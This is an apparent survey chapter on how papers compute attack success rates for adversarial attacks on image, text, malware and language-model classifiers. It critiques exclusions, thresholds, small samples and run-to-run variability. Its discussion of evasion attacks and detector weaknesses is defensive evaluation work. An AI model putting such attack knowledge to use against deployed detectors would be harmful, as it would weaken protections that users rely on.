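If clean accuracy is below 50%, the median distance over all samples is zero, however robust the model's correct answers are. The five-layer network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 44.73%, so its median is zero when misclassified samples are included. When they are excluded, the median is more than 8 colour steps, because the network provably keeps about 72% of its correct answers at that perturbation size. A paper that reports a median distance should state which samples it includes and give the clean accuracy.

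### Defences that reject suspicious inputs

Some defences try to detect altered inputs and refuse to classify them. An attack must then fool the classifier and also get past the detector. Lorenz and colleagues measure this with success under detection, which they calculate as

$$\text{success under detection} = \text{ASR} \times \text{share of altered images the detector misses}$$

This formula leaves out false alarms, which are unaltered images that the detector rejects. A detector that rejects every image reduces success under detection to zero but makes the classifier useless.

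Lorenz and colleagues don't report false alarm rates, but readers can work them out from the F1 scores, which combine the share of altered images detected with the share of flagged images that were altered. The table assumes that half of each test set was unaltered. It includes a result from an earlier paper that used the same measure, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021). All the attacks had an ASR of 100% without the detector.

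| Attack and dataset | Success under detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 0.33% | 6% |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 50% |
| AutoAttack, ImageNet (earlier paper) | 0.7% | 29% |
| DeepFool, ImageNet at 128 pixels | not given | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 detector for AutoAttack works well, although it rejects 6% of ordinary images, which might be too many for some uses. The DeepFool detector on the same dataset is barely better than chance, because it flags 53% of altered images and 50% of unaltered ones.

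The earlier paper reports a detection accuracy of 99.3% on ImageNet, but that is only the share of altered images the detector catches. The classifier's clean accuracy is about 78%. If the detector rejects 29% of ordinary images whether or not the classifier labels them correctly, the system accepts and correctly classifies only about 56% of ordinary images.

In the last row, the detector misses no altered images and has an F1 score of 66.67%, the same as a detector that flags everything. The attack's success under detection would be 0%, the best possible score for the detector, but Lorenz and colleagues left that entry blank.

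Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold becomes stricter. A simpler option is to fix the false alarm rate in advance. Uesato and colleagues set it at 1% for a detector that flags images unlike its training data. The detector caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples, but none when they changed the attack to make the images look typical as well as fool the classifier. The attacks in Lorenz and colleagues' tests were not designed to evade the detector, so their success rates under detection are also lower bounds.

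## Text classifier attacks: several formulas under one name

Text classifiers sort writing into categories, such as positive and negative reviews or toxic and harmless comments. Attacks on them usually replace words with near-synonyms or introduce misspellings until the predicted label changes. Papers on these attacks use "attack success rate" (ASR) for several quantities. An edit can also change what the text means, so that the model's new label is correct, which rarely happens with small pixel changes to images.

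### Successful, failed and skipped texts

Much of this research uses an open-source software library called TextAttack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, reimplemented 16 published attacks so that researchers could compare them on the same models and texts. The library has three types of result, listed in TextAttack's *Attack Result API Reference*:

- **Successful:** the attack flipped a correct answer.
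- **Failed:** the attack found no permitted edit that changed a correct answer.
- **Skipped:** the model was wrong from the start, so the library didn't attack the text.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 wrong, so the library skipped them. The attack flipped the prediction on 128 of the other 157 and failed on 29. The library reports an ASR of 128/157, or 81.5%, and an accuracy under attack of 29/200, or 14.5%.

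The library also reports the average share of words changed (15.5%), the average number of queries (32.7) and the average length of a text (about 19 words). According to the documentation, the first two describe "157 successful attacks", but only 128 attacks succeeded, so it is unclear whether they include the failures. This can matter a lot when comparing attacks.

As on RobustBench, ASR and accuracy under attack can rank models differently. Morris and colleagues trained one sentiment classifier normally and another on examples from the TextFooler attack. The table shows each model's accuracy, with the implied ASR in brackets.

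| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained against TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30% | 61.85% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.23% (97.1%) | 29.63% (52.1%) |
| Pruthi (typing errors) | 59.01% (23.7%) | 52.60% (15.0%) |
| HotFlip (word swaps) | 64.57% (16.5%) | 55.75% (9.9%) |

The training clearly helps against TextFooler. It also lowers the ASR of the two weaker attacks, but the trained model classifies fewer samples correctly under those attacks than the untrained model does, because it lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

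### One result, four success rates

Suppose a classifier with two labels gets 860 of 1,000 texts right. An attack flips 700 of those 860 answers and corrects none of the 140 wrong ones. Different papers would report different success rates for this attack.

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) defines ASR as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of texts whose predicted label changed by the number selected for testing. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) counts only texts the classifier initially labeled correctly, as the TextAttack library does. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021)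 divides the number of texts misclassified after editing by the number edited, which equals the error rate under attack if the attacker edits all 1,000 texts.

The last column shows what happens if the edits also correct 40 of the 140 wrong answers.

| Formula | No recoveries | 40 recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference (Saxena) | 70 points | 66 points |
| Changed labels ÷ all texts (Alshahrani and colleagues) | 70% | 74% |
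| Flips ÷ initially correct texts (Chrabąszcz and colleagues) | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Wrong after editing ÷ all edited texts (Mozes and colleagues) | 84% | 80% |

Recoveries lower the accuracy difference but raise the share of changed labels.

The accuracy difference, like the all-sample success rate, can't exceed clean accuracy. For Saxena's target models, clean accuracy ranged from 79.9% to 92.2% on standard test sets of film reviews.

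*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) uses an ambiguous definition, dividing successful attacks by the "total number of attacks". In the example, this gives 81.4% if initially misclassified texts are skipped and 70% if they are attacked. The paper reports 100% against a model that is about 91% accurate on film reviews, so the rate can't be right-to-wrong flips divided by all texts. The result is consistent with either skipping the misclassified texts or counting them as successes.

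### The Arabic study's success rates and "accuracies"

Alshahrani and colleagues argue for keeping initially misclassified texts because they tested a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and removing those texts would, in their view, give the attacker inside knowledge of the model. But the researchers can exclude the texts when they calculate the success rate after the attack, without telling the attacker anything. Their attacker can also get the model's prediction for any text, so an attacker who knows a review is negative can already see whether the model classifies it correctly.

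When a success rate includes texts the model had already misclassified, the usual ASR is uncertain, as in the GoogLeNet example. On hotel reviews, a small network called WordCNN had a clean accuracy of 75%, and the attack changed its label on 50% of the texts. If the 1,000 sampled texts were typical of the test set, WordCNN's usual ASR could be anything from 33% to 67%. For BERT, a larger language model, the range is 41% to 61%. Because these ranges overlap, the published success rates can't show which model is more fragile.

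Their before-and-after "accuracy" is also misleading, because it is the average of the model's prediction scores. For WordCNN on hotel reviews, it falls only from 32.09% to 32.05%, although half the labels changed. A real accuracy on 1,000 texts would be a multiple of 0.1%, and neither figure is.

This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that BERT is more susceptible to the attack than the two older kinds of network. BERT's average score fell by 14.7 points on hotel reviews and 26.9 on social media posts, while the other models lost less than 6 points. But the attack changed about the same share of labels for all three models on hotel reviews (50% to 51%), and on social media posts it changed fewer for BERT (26%) than for WordCNN (30%). BERT's scores could drop more because they started at around 90%, compared with 32% to 47% for the others.

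### Low accuracy and unbalanced labels

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested three language models on five Polish datasets, with clean accuracies ranging from 33% to 87%. With simulated typing errors, the Polish model Bielik had a similar ASR on a cyberbullying dataset (45.2%) and a set of product and university reviews (43.2%). But its clean accuracy was 65% on the first and 33% on the second, so the typing errors turned correct predictions into wrong ones for about 29% of all cyberbullying texts and only 14% of all reviews.

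Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained several smaller classifiers to choose which words to edit. One of them, HerBERT, gave the same label to every text in the cyberbullying dataset, like the classifier that always outputs "cat". Its accuracy was still 86.6%, because most of the texts have that label. Its ASR would have been zero, but the researchers noticed the problem and left the model out.

Accuracy under attack would not have revealed the problem either, because it would have stayed at 86.6% for HerBERT, and the published averages imply about 87% for the two classifiers that had trained properly. The F1 score, which here weights both labels equally, was 0.464 for HerBERT and 0.660 and 0.684 for the others. When one label is much more common than the other, results for each label are more informative than either overall measure.

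### When few texts are left to attack

Skipping texts makes the sample smaller, which increases the sampling error. If a test has $N$ texts and the model's clean accuracy is $C$, the standard error of the ASR is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{ASR} \times (1-\text{ASR})}{N \times C}}$$

This gives a 95% margin of about 2.6 points either way for the 81.4% in the worked example. Bielik correctly classified only about 163 of the 494 product and university reviews, so the margin on its 43.2% is about 7.6 points.

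Chrabąszcz and colleagues treat a model as vulnerable to a type of edit if the ASR is above 5%. For Bielik on these reviews, 5% is about eight flips out of 163. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2.5% to 9.4%, so a result close to the threshold is weak evidence of whether the true rate is above or below it.

*Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues, 2023) reports a 100% success rate for an attack on the classifier RoBERTa, tested on ten sentences from film reviews. RoBERTa misclassified one sentence before the attack, so the rate counts only the other nine, all of which the attack flipped. The 95% confidence interval for nine successes out of nine extends down to about 66%, because an attack that works 66.4% of the time would still succeed nine times in a row in 2.5% of such tests ($0.664^9 = 0.025$).

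Skipping the sentence made little difference, since ten successes out of ten would have given a lower limit of 69%. A lower limit of 95% would require 72 successes out of 72. Devabhakthini and colleagues used the ten sentences mainly to show how an attack changes the words a model relies on, but their 100% is still poor evidence of how often the attack works.

Long running times are one reason for small samples. Morris and colleagues used 1,000 texts from most datasets but only 100 from IMDB, whose film reviews are much longer, because some attacks needed more than four days for 1,000 reviews. They measured an ASR of 100% for TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, while TextFooler's original paper had reported 85.0%. If the model initially classified about 90 of the 100 reviews correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the ASR extends down to 96%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A more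 likely reason is that Morris and colleagues attacked a version of BERT they had trained themselves.

### Edits that change the true label

Readers can see a changed word, so attacks on text usually try to preserve the meaning instead of hiding the change. Many use a second language model to check that the original and edited texts are similar. Devabhakthini and colleagues point out that this model can also be fooled, so an apparent success may be the checker's mistake rather than the classifier's. An attack that tries hundreds of edits has many chances to find one that the checker wrongly accepts.

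One example that Alshahrani and colleagues count as a successful attack is likely a false success. The attack changed "good" to "excellent" at the start of a hotel review, and the model changed its rating from "Good" to "Excellent", which seems reasonable for the edited review.

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) checked how common such cases are. They ran twelve attacks on three kinds of classifier and collected 1.5 million successful examples. They attacked only texts that the classifier initially got right and, for abuse detection, only toxic ones, since attackers rarely want a filter to flag harmless comments. Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 successful examples on a five-point scale of sentiment or toxicity. The true label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of the midpoint.

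| Texts | Share that kept their label |
|---|---|
| Sentiment: tweets about climate change | 48.3% |
| Sentiment: film reviews (two datasets) | 50.7% and 52.4% |
| Toxic comments (three datasets) | 80.7% to 81.3% |
| All texts checked | 67.6% |

In one example, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier's output changed from negative to positive, and that counted as a success.

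If 67.6% of the 700 flips in the worked example were genuine, the ASR would fall from 81.4% to 55%. The model's new answer would be right on the other 227 texts, because the alteration would have changed their true label too and there are only two labels. Counting only the genuine flips follows the error-region definition of an adversarial example, with people supplying the true label of the altered text.

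False successes can also change which attack looks stronger. Across the twelve attacks, between 61.1% and 73.9% of examples kept their label. An attack with an ASR of 80% and the lowest share of kept labels would have a genuine success rate of 49%, while one with an ASR of 70% and the highest share would have 52%.

### How reliable are the human checks?

People also disagree with the official labels of unaltered texts, so checking whether an attack changed the true label requires a comparison with the originals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compared the two using 378 participants and nine attacks. Participants agreed with the official sentiment label for 88.78% of original texts and 71.86% of altered ones. If they made mistakes equally often on both, and every real change of meaning reversed the sentiment, the attacks changed the true label of about 22% of the texts,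 less than the 28% on which participants disagreed with the official label. For four of the nine attacks, the results for altered texts did not differ significantly from those for the originals.

Other checks found much smaller effects. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowdworkers judged 100 altered IMDB reviews and their originals, and their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered ones. In Maheshwary and colleagues' test, people classified 94% of altered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with Asthana and colleagues' IMDB figure of 52.4%. The studies used different attacks and scoring methods. Asthana and colleagues counted a positive or negative review as having lost its label if its median rating was neutral, which probably makes their estimate of false successes too high.

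Alshahrani and colleagues report that their altered texts had a "semantic similarity" of 86.5% to 88.5%, but this is an average rating out of five, converted to a percentage. Even texts with the lowest possible rating would score 20%. The figure doesn't show how many texts kept their label, so it can't be compared with the 67.6% in *TCAB*.

### Success rates under stricter rules

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), which shares several authors with the TextAttack paper, proposes a stricter test. Judges compare the original and edited texts and rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the edit preserved the meaning. An edit passes only if its average rating reaches a fixed threshold. According to Mozes and colleagues, success rates fall sharply when attacks must meet such standards.

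Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a film review classifier that was 93.8% accurate, and showed them its prediction after each attempt. Participants succeeded 80% of the time when they wrote reviews from scratch, and 86% when they could replace any words in an existing review. The rate fell to 49% when the new words also had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The last two rates can be compared fairly because both tasks involved changing words in existing reviews. Participants did the restricted task last, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the fall.

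The rules required edits to preserve a review's sentiment, but only 58% of the participants' successful edits did so, according to other people who rated the altered reviews. The table compares the participants' results with those of four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews. The last column is the product of the first two, and it is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating.

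| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Genuine success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The crowdworkers have a higher reported success rate than BAE and Genetic, but a lower one than both once false successes are removed. With only 170 reviews, the differences among these three genuine rates could be due to chance. Removing false successes also puts TextFooler ahead of SememePSO, by a clearer margin.

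TextFooler's 92% is also evidence that not all attacks on text work by changing its meaning. However, it covers only whether the review stayed positive or negative. An edit can keep the sentiment but make the text ungrammatical or change a factual detail, so a stricter definition of success would give a lower figure.

Small spelling changes can alter meaning too. One of the edits in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' study removes Polish accents, which can turn the word for "angle" into the one for "executioner". They limited the number of characters changed in each word and acknowledged that editing important words could make a text unintelligible, but they didn't measure how often this happened. Their ASRs may therefore count as successes some texts that people would also have misclassified.

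## Malware and file classifiers: excluding samples after the attack

Attackers want a malware detector to label malicious files as harmless, so the attack success rate (ASR) covers only malicious files, usually those the detector caught before the attack. After running the attack, some researchers also exclude files it could not handle. Those files are all failures, so excluding them can only raise the ASR.

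### Malware that needs no attack

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same one-sidedness in spam filtering, hate speech removal and fraud detection.

ASR leaves out the malware that the detector already misses, but a defender has to worry about all the malware that gets through. If the detector catches a share $C$ of malware with no attack, and attackers don't alter files that already get through, the total miss rate is

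$$1 - C\,(1 - \text{ASR})$$

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector that catches 94.48% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. Before any attack, it misses about 16,700 of the 303,000 malicious files in the test set. An attack with an ASR of 10% on the files it catches would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 15.0%, and more than a third of those misses would have happened without the attack. The paper also collects 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged when the files first appeared. An ASR measured on any of those products at the time would have excluded all 6,315 files.

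Studies differ in whether they exclude files that the classifier missed before the attack. Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, discard these files before calculating an "evasion rate". *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also reports an "evasion rate", but divides successes by all files submitted to the classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) defines ASR against the classifier as the share of malware samples labelled harmless, and mentions no exclusion.

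Excluding initially misclassified samples changes the ASR little when a detector catches nearly all malware before the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) treats an accuracy of 83.45% under attack as equivalent to an ASR of 16.55%. In the paper's tests, the same detector missed 0.81% of malware with no attack, so excluding those files would lower the ASR to about 15.9%.

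Disguising malicious files can also make a scanner catch some it had missed. Ehteshamifar, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Easy to Fool?*, therefore calculate the ASR as the share of originally caught files that get past the scanner once disguised, and count recoveries separately as a share of the files it originally missed. In their worked example, a scanner catches two of four malicious files. After the files are disguised, it misses those two but catches the other two, so the ASR is 100% even though the scanner still catches half the files. If a scanner catches none of the original files, the ASR would be zero divided by zero. They set it to zero, which gives that scanner the best possible score.

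### Moving the detection threshold

Most detectors give each file a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware and causes more false alarms. It also changes which files count towards the ASR.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 malicious files from 0 to 1. Of these, 500 score at least 0.9, 250 score between 0.7 and 0.9, 150 between 0.5 and 0.7, 60 between 0.3 and 0.5, and 40 below 0.3. An attack lowers every score by 0.2. The false alarm rates in the table are also invented.

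| Threshold | False alarms | Caught before the attack | Flips | ASR | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 750 | 250 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 900 | 150 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 960 | 60 | 6.3% | 10% |

No file flips in more than one row. At a threshold of 0.5, all 750 files from the first row are still detected after the attack, and the 150 files that flip are ones the stricter threshold had missed even before the attack. Lowering the threshold makes the files already caught harder to flip but adds new ones that are easy to flip. If enough files scored just above the new threshold, the ASR could rise, even though the detector would catch more malware both with and without the attack.

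At the lowest threshold, the detector flags every file, so no malware evades it and its ASR is zero, but its false alarm rate is 100%. A detector may therefore seem robust partly because it flags more files. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's undefended detector misses 2.13% of malware and wrongly flags 3.13% of harmless files. Three hardened versions miss about 1% of malware but wrongly flag between 6.5% and 10.4% of harmless files.

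In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) set the detectors' thresholds so that all had the same false alarm rate before comparing them. For one hardened detector, the average ASR was 40% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%.

These three figures come from different files. To compare nine detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only the malware that all nine caught, much as transfer studies use shared image sets. Over five months of test data, this left 623 files at the strictest setting and 2,152 at the loosest. The strictest setting left only 54 of the 1,337 malicious files collected in September 2024.

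The table shows their results for MalGuise, an attack that modifies the program itself. The figures are averages over the three false alarm rates.

| Detector | Malware caught with no attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% | 12.9% |
| Trained on attacked versions of recent malware | 70.0% | 5.1% |
| Trained on attacked versions of recent and older malware | 31.3% | 3.2% |

The detector with the lowest ASR misses 68.7% of malware before any attack. The detector in the middle row would do worse under attack only if MalGuise flipped more than 55% of the files that detector catches. That is possible in principle, because the 5.1% covers only files that all nine detectors caught, which are probably the easiest to detect. But the rate across all the files it catches would have to be far above 5.1%, and Li and colleagues sensibly recommend the middle detector.

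### Leaving out files the attack could not improve

*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) reports two success rates for the same attack. The detector is a language model that reads a list of the functions a program calls. The attack edits this list in up to five rounds and stops as soon as the detector labels the file harmless. It chooses what to edit using an explanation tool, which estimates how much each function contributes to a malicious verdict. If the tool finds no function that contributes to that verdict, the attack makes no further edits.

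Wheeler and colleagues attacked 2,500 randomly chosen malicious files in each trial. Their general success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of files attacked. Their other rate excludes files that "could not be improved", meaning those on which the attack gave up. The table shows averages over three trials, for detectors trained on a small dataset of about 9,600 files and a large one of about 148,000.

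| Dataset | Maximum rounds | General success rate | Files left out | Rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 87.72% | 245 | 97.24% |
| Small | 2 | 88.52% | 135 | 93.81% |
| Small | 3 | 91.44% | 200 | 99.37% |
| Small | 5 | 90.81% | 222 | 99.65% |
| Large | 1 | 61.51% | 698 | 85.40% |
| Large | 2 | 65.53% | 780 | 95.34% |
| Large | 3 | 69.88% | 696 | 96.95% |
| Large | 5 | 67.36% | 589 | 88.21% |

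With one round on the small dataset, the attack succeeds on about 2,193 files and fails on 307. Leaving out 245 of the failures raises the success rate by 9.5 points. On the large dataset, the attack fails on 962 files, and leaving out 698 of them raises the rate by 23.9 points.

The exclusion also changes which setting looks best. On the large dataset, the five-round attack fools the detector on about 46 more files than the two-round attack, but its rate after the exclusion is lower, 88.21% against 95.34%. This is because the exclusion removes 780 failures from the two-round attack's denominator and only 589 from the five-round attack's. The medians of the three trials show the same reversal.

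The general rate is lower with five rounds than with three. Differences between trials are a more likely cause than the one Wheeler and colleagues suggest, which is that extra rounds may eventually work against the attacker. Extra rounds are unlikely to lower the rate because the attack stops at its first success and a five-round attack begins with the same rounds as a three-round attack. With five rounds on the large dataset, the mean general rate is 67.36% but the median is 70.96%, a wide gap for only three trials.

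Wheeler and colleagues don't say whether they removed the malware that the detector already missed before the attack. Their pseudocode attacks a file if its "class" is malicious, which could mean either its true label or the label the detector predicted. The published accuracies and false alarm rates imply that the detectors miss about 5% of malware on the small dataset and 6% on the large one, or roughly 128 and 157 of the 2,500 files.

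If the 2,500 include those files, the usual ASR depends on whether the attack counted them as successes or gave up on them. For one round, the usual ASR would be between 87% and 92% on the small dataset and between 59% and 66% on the large one. Either way, it is closer to the general rate than to the higher rate.

Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that the general rate is probably closer to real-world success, but in their conclusion they give only "close to 100%" for the small dataset and 94% for the large one. The best general rate on the large dataset is 69.88%, and the 94% doesn't match any of the averages for that dataset. Even the general rate may overstate real-world success, because the attack changes only the list of functions. They didn't build working programs to match the edited lists, and they say doing so may be difficult.

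### Exclusion before and after the attack

Which samples are initially misclassified depends only on the model's answers before the attack, so researchers can list them in advance and exclude the same ones for every attack on that model. Most of the excluded files would have counted as successes if the researchers had measured error under attack, so excluding them usually makes the attack look weaker.

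The files that Wheeler and colleagues leave out depend on the attack itself, and every one of them is a failure. If an attack has $S$ successes and $F$ failures, leaving out $x$ of the failures gives a rate of

$$\frac{S}{S + F - x}$$

This reaches 100% when $x = F$, however few successes there are. An attack that fools a detector on 10 of 1,000 files and gives up on the other 990 would score 100%, while one that fools it on 600 and keeps trying on the other 400 would score 60%.

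In Wheeler and colleagues' study, the attack seems to stop mostly before it has changed the file, so they aren't simply deleting failures after seeing the results. But the detector still catches the files on which the attack stops, and another attack might have evaded detection on them.

The higher rate still helps explain why an attack fails, provided it is reported with the share of files it covers. In one round on the large dataset, the attack could start on 72.1% of files and succeeded on 85.4% of those, for a general rate of about 61.5%. Most failures therefore came from files the attack never changed, which is useful to know when trying to improve it.

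A restriction based on the files themselves is easier to defend. For instance, Li and colleagues use MalGuise only on 32-bit Windows programs, which anyone can identify without running the attack. The resulting ASR applies to that kind of program.

A file can be left out of part of an attack and still count in the denominator. Kozák and Jureček run one attack on every file, then a different one only on the files where the first failed, and count the successes of both. Their best pair of attacks achieved an average evasion rate of 15.9% against leading antivirus products, compared with about 12% and 2% for the two attacks separately.

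### Low flip rates from ignoring the evidence

A classifier can also resist an attack because it does not use the information the attack changes. *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (Ibrahim and Salama, 2026) tested this with 700 encrypted files. Each file had to be matched to one of seven encryption methods, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

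They compared three trained classifiers with a simple rule based on how language models had answered the same kind of question. The rule uses only file size, mainly whether the number of bytes is a multiple of 8 or 16. The most accurate trained classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses statistics about the file's contents as well as its size. The other two, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), are simpler models.

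The "flip rate" in the table is the share of all predictions that change, whether or not they were right, so it isn't an ASR.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Flip rate, 10 random bytes changed | Flip rate, 16 zero bytes added at the start | Flip rate, file size changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size rule (three versions) | 44.4% to 51.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 61.6% | 8.6% | 76.1% | 100% |
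| Logistic regression | 43.4% | 0% | 48.3% | 100% |
| Linear SVM | 43.6% | 0% | 47.1% | 100% |

Changing bytes can't affect a rule that doesn't use them. Adding 16 bytes changes the file's size, but a multiple of 8 or 16 remains one, so the rule's output stays the same. The 100% in the last column is harder to interpret because Ibrahim and Salama don't describe how they changed the size.

Ibrahim and Salama call the rule's robustness "vacuous". Its ASR under content changes would also be zero, so its accuracy is more informative than its ASR. On a larger set of 7,000 files, the rule classified 47.2% correctly and the random forest 69.2%, so the file contents hold useful evidence that the rule ignores.

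But "vacuous" is a little too strong. Adding the 16 bytes leaves the random forest's answer unchanged on only about 167 of the 700 files. The forest's accuracy is then at most 24%, unless the change also corrects some wrong answers, while the rule's accuracy stays at 44% to 51%. The rule would be the better choice if an attacker could only add those bytes, but it would be a poor choice if the attacker could change the file size freely.

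Li and colleagues' undefended malware detector shows a similar pattern. MalGuise flips only 12.9% of its classifications, although the same attack had an ASR above 90% on another detector. Li and colleagues think this is because their detector converts each program into an image and responds mainly to the image's overall structure, while MalGuise changes only small parts. When they altered the whole image directly, within a small perturbation budget, the ASR was 100%.

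## Language models whose answers vary from run to run

The usual attack success rate (ASR) counts only samples the model got right before the attack. Most of the classifiers covered so far always give the same output for the same input, so whether a sample counts is fixed. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Whether a question counts as "initially correct" therefore depends partly on chance, and so does the measured ASR.

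### The success rate of an attack that does nothing

Suppose the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, independently on each run. Researchers ask every question once, keep those the model got right, and ask them again after an "attack" that changes nothing. A question becomes a flip if the model gets it right the first time and wrong the second time, which has probability $p_i(1-p_i)$. Dividing the expected number of flips by the expected number of initially correct answers gives the apparent ASR:

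$$\text{ASR}_0 = \frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum p_i} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(p^2)}{\text{mean}(p)}$$

For example, take 1,000 questions. The model always gets 500 of them right and gets each of the other 500 right 60% of the time. These are the expected counts:

| | Right on second run | Wrong on second run |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on first run** | 680 | 120 |
| **Wrong on first run** | 120 | 80 |

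Accuracy is 80% on both runs, so the expected accuracy drop is zero, but the apparent ASR is 120/800, or 15%. All the flips come from the 500 uncertain questions. The model gets 300 of those right on the first run and misses 40% of those 300 on the second.

The 120 recoveries balance the flips because each question is as likely to be answered right and then wrong as wrong and then right. Accuracy therefore varies little from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

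The formula also limits how large the do-nothing rate can be. Since the mean of $p^2$ is the square of the mean plus the variance, and the mean of $p$ is the expected clean accuracy $C$,

$$\text{ASR}_0 = (1 - C) - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{C}$$

An attack that changes nothing can't have an ASR above the model's ordinary error rate. Its ASR equals the error rate if the model has the same chance of answering every question correctly, and is zero if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. For a model with 80% accuracy, the ASR of such an attack can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

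### What excluding wrong answers removes

*SoundBreak* excludes initially misclassified samples to keep ordinary errors out of the ASR. This removes all the errors on questions the model always gets wrong, but only some of the errors on questions it sometimes gets wrong. In the example, the error rate under the do-nothing attack is 20%, and the exclusion lowers it only to 15%. If the model always got the same 200 questions wrong, the exclusion would lower it to zero.

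The error-rate limit helps show which of the study's results could be chance. The study's main model is 95.6% accurate on the AVQA question set, so an attack that does nothing could score at most about 4.4%. The strongest attack scores 96%, which randomness can't explain. But attacks built on two other models score only 1.8% and 2.0% against the main model, and those scores could be due entirely to variation between runs.

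On Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, the model is 80.7% accurate. Seven attacks trained on AVQA have attack success rates (ASR) between 7.9% and 13.8% there, all below the 19.3% limit. The attacks probably have some effect, since accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points under each one, but some of the flips may be due to chance. The average ASR is 10.8%, and the average relative accuracy drop is 6.0%. If both figures come from the same runs, recoveries offset nearly half the flips. It is unclear whether they do, because five of the seven AVQA results show an accuracy drop that is impossible given the reported ASR.

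*SoundBreak* fixes the random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random choices, and notes that success rates are sensitive to the starting point. Fixing the seeds makes a result repeatable but doesn't show how many answers would change with different seeds. A second clean run would show this, but the study doesn't report one.

### How much answers vary

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked language models each multiple-choice question ten times. They call a model consistent on a question if it gives the same answer at least nine times, whether or not the answer is right. The table shows results for two of their models on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

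| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% of questions |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.7 | 63.4% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% |

At temperature 1.0, the smaller model was inconsistent on half the questions over the ten runs, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The published shares of consistent and inconsistent answers imply that its do-nothing ASR is between about 8% and 30%, compared with about 1% to 7% for the larger model at the same temperature. An attack that scored 8% on the smaller model might therefore have had no effect, while the same score on the larger model would be hard to explain by chance.

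Two models with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in consistency. On a set of medical exam questions, BioMistral-7B and an IBM Granite model were both about 37% accurate at temperature 0.3, but BioMistral-7B was consistent on 75% of the questions and the Granite model on 29%. A do-nothing attack would probably have a higher success rate on the Granite model.

### Setting the temperature to zero

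At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same question. In practice, small numerical differences in the computation can change which token is most likely. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, explains that this affects only the few items on which the model's top two options are almost equally likely. Random sampling can change any answer the model is less than certain of. The variation that remains at temperature zero matters most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because an early difference can grow over many steps.

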